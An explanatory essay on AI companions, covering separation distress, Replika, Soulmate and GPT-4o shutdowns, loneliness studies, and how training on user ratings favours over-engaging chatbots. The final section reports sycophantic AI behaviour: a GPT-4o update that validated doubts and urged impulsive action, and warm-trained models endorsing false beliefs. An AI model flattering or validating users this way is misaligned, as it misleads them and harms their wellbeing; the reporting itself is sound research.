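Excitement fades even in good marriages, but spouses usually come to understand each other better. In the trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went on, yet sadder when the conversations ended, a sadness that Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both daily access to the AI and a paid task. Losing the task might make anyone a little sad, but that applied equally to people with a colder AI.

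Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person separately. They used separation distress to measure wanting, and ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was to measure liking. Both rose in 44.8% of people and both fell in 19.1%. In 12.7%, liking rose and wanting did not. The remaining 23.4% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency.

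That last figure is not an estimate of how many people became dependent. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 43%. If the two were unrelated, about 29% of people would have shown both by chance, more than the 23.4% who did. Being sad that something is over is also not quite the same as wanting to go back to it.

The difference between the groups is more informative, because the AIs were assigned at random. For every 20 people given a relationship-seeking (warm) AI instead of a relationship-avoiding (cold) one, one more person showed this pattern. Judging by the reported odds, the rates were roughly 26% and 21%, so about four in five of those who showed the pattern with a warm AI would have shown it with a cold one too. The effect was larger when comparing warm AI and emotional topics with cold AI and politics, with one extra case for every 12 people.

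### No discernible effect on health

Kirk and colleagues found that after four weeks, relationship-seeking AI had made no discernible difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effects were −0.02 and +0.05 standard deviations, and both were precise enough to make an average harm as large as 0.20 very unlikely. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop of that size in satisfaction with other people with a sycophantic AI. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure this outcome, so both results could be right. They also compared relationship-seeking AI with a cold AI, so their study doesn't show whether either is better than no AI.

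People felt slightly better right after talking to a warmer AI, by about 3 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Discussing feelings rather than politics left people's emotional health slightly worse at the end, by 0.09 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues ran another trial to see what a month of conversations does. In this trial, 1,506 people talked to the AI once and came back a month later. At the end of each trial, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it once. People who talked about politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had talked to the AI once, while those who talked about their feelings did not. This might mean that emotional conversations do no direct harm but take up time that would be better spent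 on something else. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and people willing to chat with an AI every weekday for a month may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation.

Very warm AI produced less attachment than moderately warm AI. Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship all tended to peak when the researchers added about half of the vector. With all of it, people seem to have found the AI off-putting, perhaps because it claimed feelings and experiences that they knew it couldn't have. Commercial models are already near the peak, so this isn't very reassuring. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased steadily. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the researchers' model with roughly a quarter of the vector added.

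Some of the effect may also come from flattery. The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the trial can't show which of the two made people sad to leave.

### Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

Friends move away or drift apart, but an AI companion stays available for as long as its maker keeps running it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists this lack of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait, along with companions' vulnerability to being discontinued. A relationship that might otherwise last for decades can end because the company has funding problems or a regulator intervenes.

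In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied with requests to change the subject. In late March, the company let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

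*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in the weeks before and after the update. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. Users were posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose, by about 11 percentage points. That share did not rise like this at the same time a year earlier or after another Replika update. Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, while posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. When the researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, they found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

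Some users were grieving, but many had paid for a feature and wanted their money back. De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate grief from disappointment by asking 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika (both 75 out of 100), but they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product, at 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand. Only a pet scored higher, at 75. These are predictions, which people often get wrong, and the researchers recruited through Replika's official online communities, where devoted users gather.

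An update can feel like a loss to users even when it improves their companion. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of AI companions to imagine an update. They expected to mourn at a level of 14 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 21 if it understood language better, and 40 if it could now talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. In the last case, most still agreed that the new version was technically more capable.

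The app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, with about a week's notice. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) collected answers from 58 users in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorically or literally. Many saved their companion's personality to recreate it on another platform, often with the companion's help. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many turned to other users for support. Banks worries that people outside these communities won't recognise such losses, leaving some users to grieve alone.

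When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o was not sold as a companion, but some users had become attached to it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% showed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% showed practical dependence on it, for example in creative work, and about 6% showed both. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, and one complained of no longer being able "to pick who I talk to".

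OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days but retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them may not have been attached to it, because OpenAI had restored it partly for users who needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model.

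De Freitas describes a later paper that compared users' reactions to Replika's change with reactions to the arrival of GPT-5. Both groups were upset, but Replika users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, and more of them wrote as if the companion were gone for good. This fits the fact that more people use Replika for a relationship. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were the most likely to show signs of poor mental health.

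### Comparing many disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or closed a companion. The researchers collected many cases because a single case might attract study for its unusually dramatic reaction. For 19 of the 30, they used software to classify 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments for signs of distress, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. To allow for other events in the news, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. More disruptions have followed since the study period. In July 2026, for example, two Chinese apps dropped their companion features because of new rules, Sixth Tone reports.

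After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal feelings by 12%. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal feelings is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. Loneliness and depression did not clearly rise on average, but they did after some kinds of disruption.

Users' distress depended most on whether the change took away something they relied on for the relationship. When it did, the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 46% more than after other disruptions, and the odds of loneliness by about 35% more. Blocking romantic conversations was classed as such a loss, even though the companion was still there. Removing an app from Apple's store while leaving its website running was not, because users could still reach the same companion. The extra anxiety, depression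 and stress after the more serious disruptions tended to fade within the two weeks.

These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues left out changes with no record of users reacting badly, unless the companion had disappeared altogether.

Posts are also weak evidence about typical users. The 1,482 #Keep4o posts came from just 381 accounts, an average of about four each. People who post about a companion are probably more attached to it than people who don't, and the posts leave out users who switched to another app without complaint. Lai points out that people who post may also exaggerate their grief because they are writing for an audience.

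Distressed posts can become more common without anyone becoming more distressed. Suppose 100 people post on a forum and 10 of them are anxious. A change to the app then prompts 20 other anxious people, who usually only read, to post. The share of anxious posters rises from 10% to 25%, though nobody feels any worse. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same people, including those who never post, before and after a disruption.

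### Endings that hurt less

Warning people that a companion is about to end seems to reduce their distress. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 people talk to an AI companion, which then either stopped suddenly or gave notice that it was about to end. Those who had notice felt less loss, especially less sadness, and people who had bonded more strongly benefited most. But with only 26 people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and losing a companion met in an experiment is very different from losing one after two years.

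Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between properly and poorly announced disruptions, but depression increased faster in the days after a poorly announced one. Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version, seemed to matter more than the announcement at first. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no such help. The study covered only 19 disruptions, though, so it is hard to separate the effects of different precautions.

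Letting users restore the old version of a companion has mixed effects. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested. Users expected to mourn less if they could restore the original (39 out of 100, compared with 51). But when the companion had not changed, the offer to restore it raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because people wondered what the company had done to make the offer necessary.

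Losing a companion may be harder on users who wrongly hope to get it back. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied Reddit posts about companions that had ended or changed, and found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix it. They describe this as an ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. Replika users faced this kind of loss for seven weeks in 2023. A button that restores the old companion could spare users this, but a vague promise to look into the matter might prolong it.

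Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that users felt more closure when they ended the relationship themselves. This may be because people are most likely to leave once they are already less attached, so forcing others to choose an ending might not help them. People who choose to leave can still be distressed. One married man deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world, and afterwards felt "empty" and "broken". Most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees who broke up with their companions later went back.

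Giving users a chance to say goodbye to a companion may be worthwhile. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 60% to 68% of those who said goodbye felt more positive afterwards, except among those who had the coldest AI, of whom only 42% felt more positive and 16% felt worse. These people had chosen to say goodbye, so it might help less for someone who didn't want to. The finding is consistent with Klimczyk's interviews with video-game players, in which a fulfilling ending seemed to protect against emptiness.

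Companions could also be designed to end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed one in the form of a cloud, with a life cycle that the user knows about from the first day. Users are meant to practise social skills with it and apply them in their relationships with people once it has gone. Most companions lack such an endpoint, although a user who has grown fond of the cloud may dread its end.

### Grief, withdrawal or contrast

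Many users call their distress grief, but they might use the same word for withdrawal or a contrast effect, and the three explanations lead to different predictions. *How AI Companionship Develops* defines withdrawal as unpleasant feelings when someone stops an activity or suddenly does much less of it. A contrast effect could make people unhappy because whatever replaces the companion seems worse than it would to someone who had never had one.

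| | Grief | Withdrawal | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hurts | Losing this particular companion | Going without the activity | Having to settle for something worse |
| Getting an equally warm chatbot with a different personality | Helps little | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |
| Spending weeks with no chatbot | Sadness comes and goes, often with reminders | Worst at first, then eases | Eases as the memory of the companion fades |
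| Effect on other pleasures | May dull them all | May dull them all | Mostly spoils what the companion did well |

There is some evidence that the distress can come from grief, withdrawal or a drop in the companion's quality. Soulmate users who rebuilt the same personality elsewhere evidently wanted that particular companion, not just any friendly chatbot, which suggests grief. The example of the imagined companion that became more capable but fell in love with hundreds of other people also suggests grief. Neither withdrawal nor a drop in quality explains the mourning very well in that case, because the companion had improved and would still have been available at any hour.

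Withdrawal fits the results of Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which sadness grew as people enjoyed a warm AI less. But a higher dose of an addictive drug usually creates more dependence, whereas the warmest AI in the trial produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. De Freitas and colleagues' survey gives withdrawal some further support, because how often people used something was a better predictor of how much they expected to mourn it than whether it was a companion, a car or a pet. Yet people also spend more time with whatever they love, so grief could explain this result too.

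Many of the complaints about GPT-5 fit a contrast effect, since users called it less creative and less pleasant than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 may have been worse for their purposes, which would explain the complaints without a contrast effect. Crespi's experiments with rats suggest a way to test for one. If people who had never used GPT-4o enjoyed talking to GPT-5 much more than similar people who had lost GPT-4o, the second group's disappointment would come at least partly from comparison.

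Some of the anger came instead from having a choice taken away. A person angry for that reason should feel better as soon as the old model is restored, even if she never selects it again.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would all talk to the same companion for a month and then lose it. Researchers would randomly give some of them a chatbot with the same personality under a new name, some an equally warm chatbot with a different personality, and some nothing. For several weeks, they would ask participants how much they missed the companion and how much they had enjoyed seeing friends, doing a crossword or going for a walk. Trials such as Kirk and colleagues' already end by taking the AI away, so researchers could do much of this just by continuing to ask questions afterwards.

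## Escape and time taken from other people

An AI companion could also spoil the woman's dinners with her friend by taking up the evenings she would have spent keeping up the friendship. When someone uses a companion or a virtual world to escape, the lost time can make them want to escape more. Suppose a man has a bad month at work and starts spending two extra hours a week in a virtual world. He leaves messages unanswered and skips football, which makes the next month a little worse, so he adds more time. If each increase is half the size of the last, his use levels off at four extra hours a week. If each increase is 90% of the last, it levels off at 20. If each increase is at least as large as the last, his use grows until he has no free time left.

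That percentage depends partly on how quickly his life suffers from neglect. A sister will probably forgive two months of silence, but new friends may stop inviting him. It also depends on how appealing the virtual world is, and a better one could keep a loop going that used to settle down. The loop can also run in reverse. If an old friend gets him to play football again, his week improves and he wants the virtual world a little less.

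### Two reasons to escape

The psychologist Frode Stenseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of escapism. In self-suppression, people absorb themselves in an activity to keep unpleasant thoughts and feelings away. In self-expansion, they do it to gain something, such as a new skill or a pleasure missing from the rest of their life. In their survey of recreational runners, self-suppression went with lower well-being and self-expansion with higher. The runners all did the same healthy activity, so the motive may explain the difference, although unhappy people also have more to suppress.

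The loop fits self-suppression much better. A man who enters a virtual world to avoid thinking about problems at work comes back to the same problems with less time to fix them. If he goes there to learn to paint, he spends just as much time away from his football team, but he comes back better at painting. The two motives can also mix. Someone might start talking to an AI companion for fun and find, a few months later, that she mostly does it after arguments with her boyfriend.

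In their contribution to *Exploring the Darkverse*, Taylor, tom Dieck and Jung warn that self-indulgent escapism can trigger anxiety, depression and aggression. The reverse may also be true, since anxious people have more reason to escape. To tell which came first, researchers would have to ask people how they felt and why they wanted a headset before they got one.

### How many VR users have a problem

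In *Hooked on the metaverse?*, Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2022) surveyed 754 frequent VR users about symptoms of addiction, using seven questions adapted from a scale for video game addiction. One question on the original scale is whether people play to forget about real life, so the scale partly measures escapism.

*Analysis and prediction of addiction among virtual reality users* (He, Yu and Zhang, 2025) reanalysed the answers of 702 of these people and classed 137, about one in five, as addicted. Researchers who use this scale commonly count anyone with at least four of the seven symptoms as addicted. A stricter rule requires all seven and gives a lower figure, but neither rule amounts to a diagnosis. The one-in-five figure is probably too high for headset owners in general, because Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann recruited through Facebook and Reddit groups for VR enthusiasts.

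Addiction was most common among users of social apps, at 31%, compared with 14.5% among gamers. This complicates the idea that VR takes people away from each other, since social apps are for meeting people. Someone who spends every evening in VRChat, a popular social app, may see less of her family and neighbours, but she is still spending time with other people. Such worlds are also still small. *Metaverse dependency as a psychosomatic risk of immersive platforms* gives VRChat's peak in January 2026 as 73,791 simultaneous users.

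Each extra day of VR use per week was associated with 1.54 times the odds of addiction, so a daily user has almost nine times the odds of someone who uses VR twice a week. But people who can't stop will use VR on more days, so we can learn little from this about the effects of daily use. Users who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own were also more likely to be addicted, just as they were more likely to report derealisation.

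None of these figures shows how much VR reduces the time users spend with other people, or whether users' lives were going badly before they bought a headset. Research on chatbots provides more evidence on both questions.

### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt to measure displacement. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The surveys covered well-being, how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. The second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

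The table shows standardised coefficients. A figure of −0.17 in the first column means that people one standard deviation above average in that kind of use tended to be 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with others.

| Chatbot use at the second survey | Link with time spent with others | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
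| Intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Telling it personal things | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The second column is the product of two associations. Heavier users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14), which gives −0.024. Judging by how much people's answers varied, that is about 0.03 points on the study's 7-point scale, too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

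Zhang and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. Taken at face value, contact explains a little under a third of the total link in the last column. Zhang and colleagues leave the rest out of their account only because it isn't statistically significant. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link with intensity of use was larger (−0.11) and was significant.

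It is also unclear whether chatbot use reduced people's contact with others or whether having less contact led them to use chatbots more. The researchers measured contact only once, in the same survey as chatbot use. If a woman's boyfriend moved out a month before the second survey, she might see fewer people, talk to her chatbot more and feel worse, and her answers would look the same as if the chatbot had displaced her contact with people. Because the first survey didn't measure contact, nobody can tell whether heavy users had lost company over the year or had never had much.

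Chatbot use in the first survey should be more informative because it came before the outcome. It had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start and how much they used chatbots at the end. When they simulated chatbot use at points between the surveys, use closer to the first survey had a weaker link with well-being. We would expect this pattern if people turn to chatbots when they are unhappy, but it could also mean that only recent use does harm.

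Then there are the 743 people who never came back. Most had simply left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them for paid surveys. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for what happened during the year. Someone who kept chatting every night and also made a lot of friends might have no time left for paid surveys. If people like her are missing, the link between heavy use and little company will look stronger than it is. (If the missing people had become too miserable to fill in surveys, the study could equally understate the harm.)

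The study offers some evidence about the loop. People who used chatbots intensively at the start, for any purpose, tended to use them more for companionship a year later. But about a quarter of the participants who returned a year later had stopped using Character.AI.

### How much selection could explain

Users of AI companions can look far lonelier than everyone else even if lonely people are only somewhat more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others have a companion, and that the companions have no effect on anyone. Of the 140 users, 60 (43%) would be lonely, compared with 16% of the 860 people without a companion.

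Real users do seem to select themselves in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. People who used them mainly for companionship also had clearly lower well-being. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, which is hard to explain if time spent with chatbots is the main problem.

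People aren't very good at reporting why they use chatbots. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "companion" to describe the relationship. The 11.8% may be people who use the chatbot to fill an obvious gap in their lives, so their low well-being would not be surprising.

The year-long panel by Folk and Dunn is more informative about selection. It found signs of a loop, with isolation predicting chatbot use and chatbot use predicting isolation. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the four surveys were four months apart and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed them all.

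But the loop doesn't seem to escalate for most people. Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time, and the average frequency of such use barely changed over the year. In the example of the man who skips football, the percentage would be well below 100. The loop could still be escalating for a few people without changing the average.

Folk and Dunn also asked about breakups, house moves and other upheavals, since these might cause both loneliness and chatbot use. None of them led to more chatbot use. That rules out one simple version of selection, but not a slower one, in which a friendship fades over several months and a person feels isolated, starts using a chatbot, and then feels more isolated as the friendship continues to fade.

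### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), led from Aalto University in Finland, tried to account for selection by finding similar people who didn't use a companion. They studied 1,984 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika", comparing their posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. One comparison group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third about films or cute animals. The researchers matched the groups on how often they posted, the words they used and how distressed they sounded in the earlier year. Software then estimated how many of each person's posts sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal.

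Lonely language rose by about 3% among Replika users, while it fell by between 30% and 47% in the comparison groups. That fall accounts for nearly all of the relative increase among Replika users, which was between 63% and 106%. Suicidal language among Replika users rose by between 28% and 52% relative to the comparison groups.

The fall could be regression to the mean. The researchers matched Replika users who often sounded lonely with film fans who had sounded equally lonely that year. Some of those film fans were just having a bad year and would have sounded less lonely the next year anyway. If the Replika users had been lonely for much longer, they would have gone on sounding lonely with or without the app. The data also fit the possibility that the Replika users would have recovered like the film fans, but Replika prevented it.

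Suicidal language is more worrying because it rose by about 12% among the Replika users themselves. The timing may explain part of the rise. The researchers drew users from forum posts written from January 2023 onwards, and Replika removed erotic role-play that February. Some people probably posted for the first time because they were upset about the change. Their distress would then come from losing the companion they knew rather than from having one.

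Interviews help because users can describe what happened in between. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. One young woman said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends, since "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first and to get out more, but said "I end up just being in bed alone", chatting. This sounds much like the loop. In the explanation given by Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a companion that requires no effort makes human relationships seem more demanding, and people gradually stop reaching out. On that account, people spend less time with others because of a comparison, so displacement and comparison aren't always competing explanations.

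Another interviewee instead used a companion to practise talking to a friend. Their conversations kept fizzling out, so he found a fictional character who resembled her and rehearsed what he wanted to say. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the rest talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the conversation. Time with a chatbot can therefore lead to time with people, at least when the chatbot is helping with a particular conversation.

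### When researchers decide who chats

In the four-week trial of 981 people described earlier, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran at MIT and OpenAI, those who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, the first account of the trial, reports that people given the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for people given text. These groups were assigned at random, so the voice group wasn't lonelier to begin with, and comparing them helps separate the effect of time from differences between heavy and light users. If extra minutes made people lonely, the voice group should have ended up slightly lonelier, but the researchers detected no such difference.

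This is only weak evidence that the extra time is harmless. The difference was less than two minutes a day. Across all the groups, people spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks, which is too little to displace much of anyone's social life. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Participants overall socialised slightly less by the end, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could have caused that.

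Taking AI away may be a better test, because it frees time that people were already spending on it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks interacted more with others and became less lonely. Most of them had used AI for practical help, and perhaps they started asking colleagues and friends instead. If so, AI can reduce human contact even for people who have never thought of it as company.

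Whether an AI companion takes time from other people also depends on what the user would otherwise have done with that time. People were already talking less before AI companions were common. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words spoken per day fell by about 28% between 2005 and 2019. Someone who starts using a companion now may be giving up an evening of television or scrolling rather than an evening with friends. None of the surveys of Character.AI or Replika users can distinguish between these two cases.

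### Relief that does not add up

People often feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion. De Freitas, Puntoni and colleagues tested this in several studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In another, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. The researchers expected feeling heard to matter more than the chatbot's capability, because lonely people often lack emotional support, and their results supported this.

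This finding and Folk and Dunn's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt around the time of a conversation, while Folk and Dunn asked how isolated they had felt over four months. A person could feel better after every conversation and still be no less lonely at the end of the four months.

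In a two-week experiment, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 students in their first term at university to text another new student every day, to chat with a supportive AI, or to write one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those with the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal.

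Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the chatbot, Sam, showed more empathy than the human partners, and that students felt less negative straight after texting either one. But the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and the researchers suspect that looking after someone else helps people feel less alone. A fellow student can also invite you to a party. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while very few students kept talking to Sam.

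The human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Two weeks is also a short time, and most of the students weren't very lonely to start with.

The experiment shows that whether an AI companion is good or bad for loneliness depends on what it replaces. A student who chats with Sam instead of writing a sentence in a journal loses nothing, but if she does it instead of texting a classmate, she misses out on becoming less lonely and perhaps on making a friend. She wouldn't feel worse than before, so she would have no reason to suspect that she had missed anything.

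Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which emotionally intelligent companions improved users' mental health but seemed to harm their relationships with other people. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared in augmented reality, which adds it to the user's view of the real room. A survey that covered only mood or only friendships would have missed one of these effects.

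### When nobody else is there

Some people have no time with friends that an AI companion could replace or make seem worse. They may be housebound or bereaved, or have just moved to a city where they know nobody. An hour with a companion takes no time from anyone else, and a pleasant hour is worth having even if it leaves them as lonely as before. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the year-long panel and the student experiment, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but she wouldn't want them to replace better food.

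According to the Association for Psychological Science, nobody knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely, and such people may be more at risk of becoming isolated. Because they have the fewest relationships, each one matters more. A widower whose daughter rings on Sundays could lose most of his human company if he stopped answering her calls.

Advice to see more people can also fail. One interviewee in Yuan and colleagues' study said his companion told him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me".

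People who have nobody don't always stay that way. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which callers rang people two to five times a week and listened with empathy, and the people they rang became less lonely. A fair trial for severely lonely people would give some an AI companion, some a regular caller and some neither, then count how many people each participant was talking to a year later.

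## Why training on user approval favours over-engaging systems

Companies mostly train chatbots on ratings and behaviour that they can collect within minutes or days. It would be difficult to train a chatbot on how many people its users are talking to a year later. A chatbot can do well on the short-term measures and still make the rest of a person's life worse.

### How ratings shape a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then give it examples of good replies to imitate. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies to a message, each reply gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, where the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer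 is correct, is safe and pleases users.

Training needs far more scores than people could provide, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. A rater compares two replies to the same message, A and B. The reward model gives each a score, r, and estimates the chance that the rater prefers A:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give P = 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Each time a rater chooses A, the developers adjust the reward model to raise P slightly. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score replies that nobody has rated. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such a model to tune the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained raters chose the more engaging of two replies.

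Developers can also learn from what users do. Nie and colleagues tried predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a reply a thumbs up. Such signals are free and plentiful, but they come almost immediately after the reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that slow outcomes, such as whether someone is still using a chatbot a week later, can be much harder to model. Training may ignore even the rest of the same conversation, since Nie and colleagues scored only the next reply.

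### A reply that costs her the week

Suppose the woman in the dinner example tells her AI companion about a disagreement with her friend. Reply A takes her side. She rates it 8, but her satisfaction with ordinary life over the next week is 3 points lower than it would have been. Reply B is more balanced. She rates it 7, and it doesn't lower her satisfaction. If a point of satisfaction counts as much as a point of rating, A is worth 5 and B is worth 7. Training on ratings alone favours A because the ratings don't include the 3-point drop.

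Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. If both replies start out equally likely, the best balance between score and penalty gives A with this probability, where β is the strength of the penalty:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r_A − r_B) / β))

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of A if only the rating counts | Chance of A if the next week also counts |
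|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.03% |

With a weaker penalty, the model optimises its score more strongly, which harms the user unless the score accounts for how her week goes, in which case it helps her.

Counting return visits might not solve the problem. If reply A makes her friend seem like worse company, she may return to the companion more often, and the company would record the harm as a success. The count would reflect the harm only if she blamed the app and stopped using it.

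The example assumes that what she likes now conflicts with what is good for her later. Often the two don't conflict, because she likes a clear and kind answer and it is also good for her. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often they conflict in real products.

### What has happened with general assistants

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

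The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI also missed the problem in testing. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but a small group of users appeared to like it, and the company sided with the users. The user test had the same flaw as the training, since both relied on what people liked at the time.

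In a controlled test, Han and colleagues trained versions of the Meta AI assistant partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. In a trial with real users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version with none. That is only about three more hearts per 10,000 messages, but the model's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

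In some ways, though, this version was less engaging. It asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" four times as often, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model had learned to end conversations. So training on approval may or may not produce a chatbot that tries to keep people talking, depending on when users tend to express approval.

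Training a model to sound warmer may also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, keeping the content as similar as possible, and trained five models to imitate them. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

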